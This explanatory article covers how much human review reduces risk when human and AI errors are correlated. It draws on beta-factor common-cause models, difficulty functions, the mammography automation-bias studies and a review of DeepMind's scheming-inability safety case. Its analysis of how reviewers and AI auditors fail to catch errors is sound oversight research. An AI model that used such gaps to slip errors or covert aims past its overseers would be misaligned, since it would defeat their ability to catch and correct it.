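# How much a human check reduces risk when human and AI errors are linked

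## What it means to credit a human check in a safety argument

Human review is a common safeguard on work done by AI systems. A doctor reads a diagnosis proposed by a model, or an engineer reads code written by one, and the work goes ahead only if the reviewer finds nothing wrong. People who have to show that such an arrangement is safe usually want to count the review as a reduction in risk, and often want to put a number on it. The size of the reduction they can claim depends on whether the reviewer tends to miss the same errors that the AI tends to make.

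The number usually goes into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers in aviation, medical devices and defence software must produce safety cases showing that their products stay within risk limits set by a regulator. AI companies have begun to write them too. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published one arguing that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

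One premise of DeepMind's scheming inability safety case is that ordinary oversight already stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so a model under comparable oversight would need the stealth of a top human. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found no formal threat model, worked example or empirical evidence to support this premise. They also thought the comparison with employees was weak, because an AI system can act faster than a person, can produce more output than people can realistically read, and is more prone to correlated mistakes.

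### Layers and multiplication

A layer is any check or barrier that can stop an error before it does harm. Safety engineers stack several layers, a practice called defence in depth. They do this because, if the layers fail independently, the chance that an error gets past all of them is the product of the chances that it gets past each one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this rule to attacks on AI systems, and states that it needs correcting when the layers do not fail independently.

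Assuming that errors are independent can greatly overstate how much a check reduces risk. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If all ten fail under exactly the same conditions, that chance is 10%, and nine of the techniques add nothing.

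A human reviewer adds one more factor to such a product. Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases and gets 2% of them wrong. This 2% is the AI's solo error rate, which is how often a person or a model is wrong when doing the task alone. A reviewer then reads every answer. The developer has tested the reviewer on a general set of flawed answers from any source, and the reviewer missed 5% of the flaws. This 5% is the reference miss rate. The developer multiplies 2% by 5% and claims that 0.1% of cases end in an uncaught error.

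The conditional miss probability is the chance that the reviewer fails to catch an error, given that the AI has made it. Multiplying it by the AI's error rate gives the escape probability, the chance that the AI errs and the reviewer misses the error. This equation holds by definition, without assuming that human and AI errors are independent. Substituting the reference miss rate for the conditional miss probability introduces that assumption.

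Suppose the reviewer, who missed 5% of the test errors, misses half of the errors that this particular AI makes.

| | Reviewer misses 5% of the AI's errors | Reviewer misses 50% of the AI's errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors in 10,000 cases | 200 | 200 |
| Errors that escape | 10 | 100 |
| Escape probability | 0.1% | 1% |
| Risk reduction factor | 20 | 2 |
| Dependence ratio | 1 | 10 |

The risk reduction factor is the number of errors that get through without the layer divided by the number that get through with it, or one divided by the conditional miss probability. The dependence ratio is the observed escape probability divided by the escape probability expected under independence. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes this ratio for AI systems that write and check software, and notes that it equals the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own flaws divided by the miss rate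 on flaws seeded independently of the AI. The paper is conceptual and has no new measurements, but its definition makes independence measurable for a given AI and reviewer. The ratio can be below 1 if the reviewer is especially good at catching the errors this AI makes.

The lower a reviewer's reference miss rate, the higher the dependence ratio can be. It can reach 20 when the reference miss rate is 5% and 100 when it is 1%, and at either maximum the reviewer catches nothing. Where nobody has measured the ratio, worst-case bounds still limit the escape probability, though the crudest of them is just the AI's own error rate. Some reviewers who are listed as safeguards do catch almost nothing. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment. It recommends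 that organisations explicitly test reviewing power, including whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority they need.

### Two versions of the independence assumption

One way to credit a human check is to multiply the human's error rate by the AI's, each measured alone. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) does this for laboratory safety, with the AI checking the researcher. A researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI that spots 60% would together miss 20% × 40%, or 8%. This holds only if their errors are independent, and Radpour warns that errors become correlated when people defer uncritically to wrong AI output. Radpour still argues that an advisory AI's errors are largely uncorrelated with human lapses of attention, but does not measure the overlap. If the AI missed 70% of the hazards that the researcher misses, instead of 40%, the pair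 would miss 14%.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes how a hospital could test this version before relying on it. Clinicians and a model work the same cases separately, and the hospital counts how often both are wrong. In the paper's invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinicians get 9.5% wrong and the model 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases, but the hospital finds 1.5%, which is 2.1 times as many. The clinicians are therefore wrong on 20% of the cases the model gets wrong, compared with 9.5% overall.

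Even a perfect result on that audit would not establish how often a person misses wrong answers, because doing a task and checking an answer are different jobs. Someone who would have got the case wrong may still notice that a proposed answer makes no sense, while someone who would have got it right may approve a fluent wrong answer. A solo error rate is therefore a poor estimate of a miss rate unless the person actually works the case alone.

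The other version uses a miss rate measured on other errors, as the developer did above with the 5%. It is the better of the two because it at least measures checking. It requires that the AI's errors be no harder to catch than those in the test set, and a test set can differ from real use in ways that are easy to overlook, such as the mix of cases. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) illustrates this with made-up but realistic figures for breast screening, where software marks suspicious areas on X-ray films for a human reader. The same readers using the same software miss 23.5% of cancers in a trial where one cancer in five is difficult, and 18.9% in ordinary screening, where one in ten is. In this example, the trial overestimates the miss rate in real use. A developer who tests reviewers on obvious mistakes and then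 deploys a model whose remaining mistakes are subtle would underestimate it.

### Two routes to dependence

A person and an AI can make linked errors without any contact between them, because some cases, such as a blurred scan or an ambiguous instruction, are hard for both. Difficulty functions describe this in detail by giving the probability of failure for each possible case, while the beta factor used in reliability engineering is a single number, the fraction of a component's failures that come from shared causes. The AI's output can also link their errors by swaying the reviewer, who may accept a confident answer or check less carefully because the system is usually right.

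*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) gives evidence of both routes on the same X-rays. The researchers assembled 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, and chose many cancers that the marking software had got wrong. Twenty readers saw the films with the software's output, and 19 others saw them without it. Each reader decided which patients to recall for further tests.

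| What the software did with the cancer | Missed by readers without the software | Missed by readers who saw its output |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it correctly (10 cancers) | 10% | 19% |
| Marked only the wrong places (11 cancers) | 34% | 47% |
| Left the films unmarked (9 cancers) | 54% | 79% |

Readers in the middle column missed more than half of the cancers the software had left unmarked, but only a tenth of those it had marked correctly. Their errors were linked to the software's even though they never saw its output. Readers who did see the output missed 79% of the unmarked cancers, and the researchers suspect that many of them took the absence of a mark as reassurance that the patient was healthy.

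The comparison between the two groups is weaker than it appears because the researchers added the second group only after the first had produced surprising results, so they could not assign readers at random. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on film, but without them the miss rates for unmarked cancers still differed clearly, at 46% and 67%. The software is also more than twenty years old, so the percentages should not go into a safety case for a current system. A newer randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, which Amoei and colleagues summarise, supports the contact route for language models. Physicians who received incorrect recommendations lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in AI literacy.

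An organisation can prevent the AI's answer from influencing the person by hiding it until the person has judged the case. This does not prevent the errors they share because some cases are hard for both.

### Three ways to arrange the check

"Human in the loop" covers very different set-ups. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) sort them by how far the person can change the result. The person may only be able to stop the system, may complete the work at the end, or may pass the work back and forth with the machine. For linked errors, what the person has seen before judging and whether the case reaches them at all matter just as much.

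In the most familiar arrangement, a person reviews the AI's answer, perhaps with an explanation, and accepts or rejects it. Both routes to dependence are possible here. The right figure is the conditional miss probability, measured while reviewers see the AI's real errors and real explanations.

When a person and an AI judge in parallel, each works the case alone and somebody then compares their answers. Until that comparison, their errors can be linked only because some cases are hard for both, so a measured rate of joint error is informative. That rate can even overstate the danger when there are more than two possible answers, because two wrong diagnoses may differ and the comparison then reveals the error. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always agree. The process is weakest after the comparison, when somebody has to settle a disagreement and the AI's answer can sway a person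 who was right. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending such cases to a second, independent clinician.

Readers also have to follow the intended order in practice. Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers told to examine the films alone first would always do so, because looking at films and software output together is quicker and the set-up may not prevent it. The clinician's answer can also influence the model's. In one trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, the model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of 58 sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, against 3% when it answered first.

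In the third arrangement, the person responds to an alarm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes overseers who monitor a system and intervene in it, optionally with an automated warning when key measures go out of bounds. If the person relies on that warning, an error that sets off no alarm never gets a human check. The conditional miss probability is then the chance of no alarm, plus the chance that an alarm sounds and the person fails to deal with it. Suppose the alarm sounds for 80% of the AI's errors and the person handles 95% of those alarms correctly. Together they stop 76% of the errors, which gives a risk reduction factor of about 4. Counting only the person's 5% failure rate would give a factor of 20, but the factor could not exceed 5 even if the person handled every alarm correctly.

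In all three arrangements a reviewer can also overturn a correct answer. The escape probability leaves this out because it covers only cases where the AI was wrong. Strigini and colleagues include it by splitting human failure into two terms, one for cases where the machine fails and one for cases where it succeeds. In the running example the AI gets 9,800 cases right. A reviewer who wrongly overturns 1% of them adds 98 errors to the 100 that escape when the reviewer misses half of the AI's errors, so the final error rate is 1.98%, against 2% with no reviewer. For some uses a wrongly rejected answer causes only a delay, and a safety case about a more serious harm can reasonably leave it out. Where both mistakes do similar harm, the risk reduction factor in that example is about 1.01 instead of 2.

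## Common-cause failure and the beta factor

A plant that must pump water in an emergency usually has at least two pumps, but the spare doesn't help if the same cause stops both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The nuclear industry has modelled such failures since the 1970s, and its simplest model describes them with a single number, the beta factor. The same arithmetic works for an AI system and its human reviewer if someone can find the right beta factor for them.

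### Why redundant parts fail together

A shared cause has two elements, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of university lecture slides. The root cause is the most basic reason for a failure, the one whose correction would prevent it and others like it. The coupling factor is whatever the failed items have in common that exposed them all to that cause. Take two pressure sensors that read the same vessel through one tap. If solids plug the tap, both sensors go blind. The solids are the root cause and the common tap is the coupling factor. A technician who miscalibrates both sensors also blinds both, and here the coupling factor is the technician. (Risk analysts have a separate method for repeated mistakes by people, which assigns a degree of dependence to successive human errors.)

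Items can also share a design, a piece of software, a maintenance procedure, a room or an interface. Sturdier parts and a controlled environment make root causes rarer and also reduce independent failures. Physical separation and diversity (using parts of different kinds) weaken the coupling.

After almost five decades of analysis, the field still has no agreed definition of a common-cause failure. Smith and Watson's 1980 definition, which Rausand and Lundteigen call perhaps the most comprehensive, excludes cascades, in which one item's failure causes the next to fail. By this definition, an ambiguous instruction that misleads both a model and its reviewer is a common cause. When a reviewer defers to the model's wrong answer, the reviewer's error is a cascade. A measured miss rate includes both kinds of error.

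### The beta-factor model

K. N. Fleming introduced the beta factor in 1975. Take two identical components, each of which fails with probability Q when the plant needs it. Some of a component's failures come from causes of its own, and the rest come from a cause that also fails its partner. Beta (β) is the share that come from shared causes. A shared cause therefore takes out both components with probability βQ. Each component also fails from its own causes with probability (1 − β)Q, and by coincidence both do so with the square of that probability. Adding the two gives:

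P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With Q at 1% and β at 0.1, the shared cause makes both components fail 0.1% of the time, and separate failures coincide 0.0081% of the time, for a total of about 0.11%. Independent components would both fail only 0.01% of the time, so the dependence ratio is almost 11. The formula ignores the overlap between shared and separate failures, which is too small to change these rounded figures.

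Adding a third component barely helps when β is 0.1. It lowers the rate at which all the components fail together from 0.108% of demands to 0.1001%, whereas three independent components would all fail on only 0.0001%. Halving β and keeping two components helps much more, lowering the rate to 0.059%.

This floor of βQ exists because the model assumes that a shared cause always fails every component in the group. Rausand and Lundteigen note that a shared cause often fails only some of them, so the model can be too pessimistic for larger groups. The multiple Greek letter model allows for this by adding parameters. Beta is still the chance that a component's failure has a cause shared with at least one other component, gamma is the chance that such a cause also fails a third, delta a fourth, and so on. If gamma is 0.5 in the example, a shared cause fails all three components on 0.05% of demands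 instead of 0.1%.

A shared cause can account for most of a system's probability of failure even if it usually leaves some components working. One of Rausand and Lundteigen's examples has three identical channels, any one of which is enough to keep the system safe. Shocks arrive at random, and each has an independent 20% chance of disabling each channel, so only 0.8% of shocks disable all three. These shocks still account for about 94% of the system's average probability of failure on demand, which is 0.037%.

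### Where the nuclear industry gets its numbers

US nuclear analysts mostly use the alpha-factor model, because they can estimate its parameters by counting events. For a group of m redundant components, the alpha factor αₖ is the fraction of failure events in which exactly k components failed. The counts come from a database that Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* lists the sources as plants' own incident reports and records from two industry systems for tracking equipment failures.

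*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives α₂ as 0.0107 for a pair of motor-driven pumps that have to start on demand. This means that both pumps fail in about 10.7 of every 1,000 events in which at least one fails to start. An alpha factor is a fraction of events, while beta is a fraction of component failures. Each double failure counts as two component failures, so these events account for about 21 of some 1,011 pump failures, a beta of about 2.1%.

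The figure depends on the cause and the type of equipment. Ma and colleagues give 0.0152 for design faults, 0.0194 for human actions and 0.0347 for the environment. Analysts start from a prior, an initial estimate drawn from wider experience, and then add the data for a particular component. The priors for pumps and generators are 40–70% below the generic one, while the priors for strainers, which filter debris out of cooling water, are two to three times higher.

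These estimates rest on few events, and the number recorded each year is falling. The database has 164 common-cause events for 1997–2001, about 33 a year, but only 13 for 2017–2020, about 3 a year. Only two of those 13 were complete failures of the whole group. Ma and colleagues warn that estimation will become harder and may need a new method. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022), which uses data from 2006 to 2020, already has little evidence for some pumps. Only five US plants have two or more turbine-driven pumps in the backup system that feeds water to the steam generators. Those pumps had no common-cause failures in the 15 years and at most one independent failure, so the published estimates for them are the same as the prior or close to it.

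Splitting the data by cause makes the estimates more uncertain. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, report that about a quarter of the cause-specific entries have an error factor above 20, and 5% have one above 10,000. The error factor is roughly the ratio of the top of the plausible range to its middle. The engineers, from the Electric Power Research Institute and the manufacturer Westinghouse, would drop every entry with an error factor above 20 and treat its value as undetermined.

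Wishart and colleagues also question which events belong in such a model. For failures from extreme environmental stress, α₂ is 0.219, about ten times the all-cause value of 0.0205. Debris that clogs a water intake can shut down the plant and disable its redundant equipment at the same time, so they would model these failures as consequences of the debris. The same approach suits human review. A known shared cause, such as a database whose errors reach both the AI and the reviewer, should have its own entry and probability in the safety case, and beta should cover the shared causes that nobody has identified.

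### Scoring beta from a checklist

An organisation without failure data can estimate beta from a checklist. The best-known is in part 6 of IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. Rausand and Lundteigen describe it as 37 questions about whether particular protective measures are in place. Twenty concern physical design, including separation and diversity, 10 concern people and procedures, 4 the environment and 3 the analysis of failures. Each yes earns points, and the total determines beta, which ranges from 0.5% to 5% for logic solvers, the units that process the signals, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves.

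Rausand and Lundteigen object that even designers find many of the questions ambiguous, that the standard does not explain the scores, and that one or two improvements may leave beta unchanged. An older checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, gives a much wider range of values for beta, from 0.1% if every item gets the best mark to 30% if every item gets the worst. It gives the most weight to operating procedures, and every mark is based on expert judgment.

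### Applying the model to human review

For human review, beta is best defined as the share of the AI's errors whose cause also makes the reviewer miss them. For example, if a model recommends a drug dose from a patient record that lists the wrong weight, a reviewer who checks the dose against the same record will approve the mistake, however carefully they work.

Suppose this is true of 20% of the AI's errors, and the reviewer misses 5% of the rest. The conditional miss probability is then:

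0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24

In the earlier example the AI made 200 errors in 10,000 cases. Here 40 of them escape because of the shared cause, and the reviewer misses 8 of the other 160 at the 5% reference miss rate, so 48 escape in total. The risk reduction factor is about 4.2, compared with the 20 expected from the reference miss rate alone. The dependence ratio is 4.8.

Because of the 20%, even a perfect reviewer working this way would let 40 errors through, so the risk reduction factor cannot exceed 5. Adding a second reviewer who reads the same record, and whose ordinary lapses are independent of the first reviewer's, reduces escaped errors from 48 to about 40. Keeping one reviewer and halving the shared fraction to 10% reduces them to 29. In this example, having a nurse weigh some of the patients again would be better than hiring another person to read the charts.

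### Whether the model transfers

The original model is for identical components, but a person and an AI system are very different. An NRC report describes a common-cause group as components that are usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. For components that differ, Rausand and Lundteigen describe a workaround that multiplies beta by the geometric mean of the two failure rates. They warn that it can give unrealistic results when the rates differ by more than about a factor of ten. Suppose an AI errs on 0.1% of cases and a person on 10%. The geometric mean is 1%, so a beta of 0.2 gives a shared failure rate of 0.2%, which is twice the AI's total error rate.

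Defining beta on the AI's errors alone, as in the 24% example, avoids this impossibility, but the value of beta then depends on whose errors the analyst counts. The 40 cases with a shared cause are 20% of the AI's 200 errors. If the reviewer would get 500 of the 10,000 cases wrong when working alone, the same 40 cases are 8% of the reviewer's errors. An analyst who multiplies beta by the AI's error rate in a safety case needs to use the 20%.

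The lack of data is a harder problem. No organisation keeps an event database for pairs of humans and AI systems, and pooling whatever records exist would be risky. Nuclear analysts have found that even pumps and strainers should not share a prior, and a reviewer's beta could differ as much between checking code and checking diagnoses. It could also change with each new version of the model, because training may remove the errors that reviewers catch easily and leave those they do not. The 15-year window that Ma and Kvarfordt use would be too long for a model that its developer replaces every few months.

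Using a beta value from hardware would be worse than having none. With a beta of 5%, the top of the IEC range for logic solvers, and a 5% miss rate on the remaining errors, the conditional miss probability is 9.75% and the risk reduction factor is about 10. The mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues suggests that beta could be much higher. Readers working without the software missed 10% of the cancers that it marked correctly and 54% of those it didn't mark, which would require a beta of about 49%. The experiment used few cases, chosen to be hard for the software, so this figure is not an estimate for real screening.

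The questions in the hardware checklists are more useful than the scores for a human reviewer checking a model, because nobody has calibrated the points for this use. A safety team can ask whether the reviewer and the model work from the same documents, whether they follow the same ambiguous guideline, and whether the reviewer has any source of information that the model lacks.

Fitting beta to a reviewer is also somewhat circular. The 49% comes from a conditional miss probability, and a team that has measured that probability for its own AI and reviewer can use it directly. Beta becomes useful for predicting the effect of a change, such as adding a second reviewer, but that prediction assumes that a shared cause always makes the AI and every reviewer fail.

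### Auditors that share parts with the AI they audit

An AI system that checks another AI system fits the original beta-factor model better, because the two may share components. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) apply the beta factor to this case in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* They propose a way to grade how independent an audit of an AI agent is. One of their three criteria is how much technical substrate the auditor shares with the audited system, meaning the underlying model, the data that shaped its behaviour, its tools, its guardrails and its hosting.

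The derivation uses a common-shock model. Each shared component has some probability, independent of the other components, of causing both systems to miss a given kind of fault. The probability that at least one component does so, γ, is one minus the product of the probabilities that each does not. If none does, each system still misses the fault independently with probability q. Each system's total miss probability is then p = γ + (1 − γ)q, and the probability that both miss is γ + (1 − γ)q². Beta is γ/p, the share of a system's misses that come from common causes.

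With k auditors that all share the same components, a fault escapes with probability γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ. Adding auditors shrinks only the second term, so Ghanem and Al-Bander conclude that no number of them can push the escape probability below γ. If each auditor misses 10% of faults, two fully independent auditors together miss only 1%, which beats a panel of any size that shares components when γ exceeds 1%. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that no level of diversity in their scheme reaches full independence on faults that a fixed rule cannot settle. A single auditor from a different model family and vendor gives a joint miss rate of 4.91%, and the most diverse arrangement gives 1.41%.

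Ghanem and Al-Bander set beta at 0.90 for two systems from the same model family and assume that an internal audit team reports 60% of the faults it learns of. They calculate that an internal audit using an AI auditor from the same family as the system it audits would find and report 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% across the parameter values they consider plausible. These percentages depend on assumptions, since they assumed most of their parameter values, and they state that beta for AI auditors has not been measured.

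One value has an indirect empirical basis. Kohli found that nine AI judges from seven model families carried only about as much information as two independent judges. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite this result and convert it into a correlation of about 0.44 between judges' errors. With a miss rate of 10%, that gives a γ of 4.6% and a beta of 0.46, roughly ten times the top of the IEC range for diverse electronics. However, the judges were scoring text, and Ghanem and Al-Bander treat it as a hypothesis that the result applies to auditing.

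Even an accurate correlation would not establish the floor. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, pointed out that the same pairwise data fit a model with no floor at all. In that model every fault has its own chance of being missed, and the chances vary smoothly from near zero to near one. Ghanem and Al-Bander accepted the point and now describe their floors as upper bounds. The two models agree exactly for one and two reviewers and separate only after that:

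| Reviewers | Fault escapes, common-shock model | Fault escapes, smoothly varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

A team that has tested only pairs therefore cannot tell whether seven more reviewers would be nearly useless or would remove four-fifths of the remaining escapes. The mammography figure of 54% is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that every reader missed the same cancers, about half of the unmarked ones, or that about half of the readers missed each cancer. More readers would help a great deal in the second case but not in the first.

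Ghanem and Al-Bander do not model the human auditor's own ability to find faults. Their model includes a human team only through the probability that it reports what the AI auditor has found. On their scale, a person who repeats an important check shares none of the listed components with the AI, so γ is zero and the formula multiplies the two miss rates. This assumes independence, the assumption this kind of model is meant to replace. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that the zero is an assumption. Reviewers with no component in common can still miss the same hard cases, as Eckhardt and Lee explained in their 1985 theory of software failure, and an inventory of components would not reveal this.

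## Cases that are hard for both the human and the machine

As the mammography experiment showed, a person and a machine can make linked errors without any contact, because some cases are hard for both. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the mathematics for N-version programming. Several teams separately write a program for the same job, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. This helps most if the versions fail independently, and Eckhardt and Lee showed that we should rarely expect them to.

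### The difficulty function

Imagine a large population of programmers who might have written the program. For each possible input x, the difficulty function θ(x) is the proportion of them whose programs would fail on x. Pick two of these programmers at random and let them work without any contact. The chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs in use, gives:

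P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the prediction under independence. On average, the programs fail independently only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard, because only then is the variance zero. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

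A reviewer does a different job from the AI, so human review needs two functions. Ghanem writes b(x) for the probability that the producer makes an error on case x, and t(x) for the probability that the checker misses that error. The escape probability is then:

P(escape) = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive if the reviewer misses more errors on the cases where the AI errs more often. Ghanem points out that it cannot be negative if a single underlying property, such as the case's ambiguity, raises both rates.

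Suppose that 10% of cases are hard for both parties:

| | Ordinary cases (90%) | Hard cases (10%) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate | 1% | 30% | 3.9% |
| Reviewer's miss rate | 1% | 30% | 3.9% |
| AI errors in 10,000 cases | 90 | 300 | 390 |
| Errors that escape | 0.9 | 90 | 90.9 |

If the reviewer's errors were independent of the AI's, 3.9% of 3.9%, or 0.15%, of cases would end in an escaped error. The true figure is 0.91%, and the difference is the covariance between the two kinds of error. The reviewer misses 23% of the AI's errors instead of 3.9%, a dependence ratio of 6, so the risk reduction factor is 4.3 instead of 26.

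A developer could measure the reviewer carefully here and still underestimate how many of the AI's errors the reviewer will miss. If the developer plants errors evenly across the normal mix of cases, the reviewer will miss 3.9% of them. But the AI makes 77% of its errors on the hard cases, where the reviewer misses 30%.

Sorting the cases into groups and multiplying the rates within each group fixes the problem in this example only because every hard case is equally hard. Suppose instead that half of the hard cases have a 60% error rate for both parties and the other half have a rate of zero. Every figure in the first two rows of the table stays the same, but an error now escapes on 1.8% of cases, and the reviewer misses 46% of the AI's errors. Grouping would miss this change because it captures only the variation between groups.

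Errors can be linked even when no case is very hard. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations, no input causes more than 10% of the programmers' programs to fail, and about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail. The average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Two programs from this population would fail together about 145 times as often as independence predicts, because nearly all the failures fall on the same 1% of inputs. A majority vote would need 17 versions to fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs, compared with five under the independence formula. On an input that more than half of the programmers get wrong, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

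The theory describes averages over many possible programmers, so two particular programs may still fail on completely different inputs. A safety case usually covers one model and a known group of reviewers, so the theory gives a reason to expect their errors to be linked, but not an estimate of how strongly. Eckhardt and Lee had almost no data on difficulty functions and had to invent theirs.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

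Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, which involved checking fifteen mostly geometric conditions. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program.

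Six of the programs never failed, and 23, including those six, succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

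The overlap between two programs' failures could be extreme. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs. An Irvine program failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall, but it failed on all 323 of those. An engineer who used the Irvine program to check the Virginia one and multiplied their failure rates would have expected almost no shared failures.

Some of the mistakes were ordinary misunderstandings. Four programmers compared two angles by comparing their cosines, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways that three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program.

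Knight and Leveson anticipated several objections. Most of the programmers were students with less than a year of work experience, but the most experienced real-time programmer among them also wrote a program with several of the common faults. The students might have had similar training, but every shared fault Knight and Leveson examined appeared in programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson accepted that their result covered only one application and small components, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines.

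Researchers disagreed more about what caused the shared failures and what to do about them. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the common faults came from ambiguity or gaps in the specification, which an earlier project had debugged. But Ron, Baudry and Monperrus report in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) that Peter Bishop's 1995 review identified ambiguous and incomplete specifications as an important source of common faults. Knight and Leveson wanted to defer using N-version programming in systems where a failure could kill people until there was more evidence, though they also said that more versions might achieve the required reliability. Les Hatton argued in 1997 that several versions could bring a useful gain even if they were not independent.

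These positions are compatible. In the two-group example, the reviewer still stops about three-quarters of the AI's errors. The experiment shows that multiplication is the wrong way to calculate the benefit of a second version, but it doesn't show how large that benefit is.

### Doing better than independence

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods, and showed that this lowers the probability that several versions fail together. For two versions, let the methods have difficulty functions a(x) and c(x). Because (a − c)² cannot be negative, a × c is never larger than the average of a² and c², so a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of two pairs that each use a single method.

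This doesn't make a mixed pair independent, but it allows the covariance to be negative, which makes the pair better than independent. The two-group example shows what that takes. Keep both parties' average rates at 3.9%, and let the reviewer find a different 10% of cases hard:

| Share of the AI's hard cases that are also hard for the reviewer | Errors that escape | Reviewer misses | Dependence ratio |
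|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.91% | 23% | 6.0 |
| Half | 0.49% | 12.5% | 3.2 |
| One in ten | 0.15% | 3.9% | 1.0 |
| None | 0.07% | 1.7% | 0.45 |

Even a reviewer who finds half of the AI's hard cases easy misses three times as many errors as would be expected if the two made errors independently. For the pair to do better than independence, the reviewer has to find the AI's hard cases easier than cases in general.

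Ghanem expects a person and a model to overlap less in their errors than two models do, because people and models are trained so differently. As one piece of evidence, small deliberate distortions that make image classifiers fail almost completely affect people much less, and only when people have very little time to look. Ghanem also says the overlap needs to be measured for each pair of person and model.

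Specialist knowledge is the most plausible way to get a negative covariance. Zietsman (2026) planted errors in short programs and asked AI models to find them without a specification. Claude, Anthropic's model, found five textbook errors in every run. In a later test, four models from three families each missed a violation of a medical coding rule in all five runs. The rule bars codes for the external cause of an injury from being the main diagnosis. A professional medical coder would probably notice the violation quickly, but a software engineer reviewing the same code might do no better than the models. The tests were small, used errors chosen to make this point and included no human reviewers, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

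Improving both the model and its human reviewers can also make them more alike. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood model software versions that their developers keep debugging. They examine a trade-off in which each version becomes more reliable but the versions may become less diverse. The equivalent in human review would be training the model and the reviewers on the same collection of past errors. Both would improve on those errors, and the errors that remained for both would be the ones missing from the collection.

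### When the machine's answer changes the reviewer's

In the covariance formula, t(x) depends only on the case, but the AI's answer can also sway the reviewer. Strigini and colleagues deal with this in their model of advisory systems by giving the human two failure probabilities for each class of case. Write h₁(x) for the probability that the person is wrong when the machine is right, h₂(x) for the probability when the machine is wrong, and m(x) for the machine's own failure probability. The pair's failure probability on that class is:

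P(wrong on x) = (1 − m(x)) × h₁(x) + m(x) × h₂(x)

Rearranging the right-hand side gives h₁(x) + m(x) × d(x), where d(x) = h₂(x) − h₁(x). The quantity d(x) is how much worse the person does when the machine fails. Averaging over all the cases brings the covariance back:

P(wrong) = average of h₁ + average of m × average of d + covariance of m and d

If the reviewer never overturns a correct answer, h₁ is zero and this becomes the escape formula.

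Suppose that, in the earlier example of two groups where the same cases are hard for both the AI and the reviewer, the reviewer also wrongly overturns 0.5% of correct answers on ordinary cases and 10% on hard ones. The AI alone gets 3.9% of cases wrong, and the pair gets 2.05% wrong. Of the pair's error rate, 1.45 percentage points come from the first term, about 0.1 from the product of the averages and about 0.5 from the covariance.

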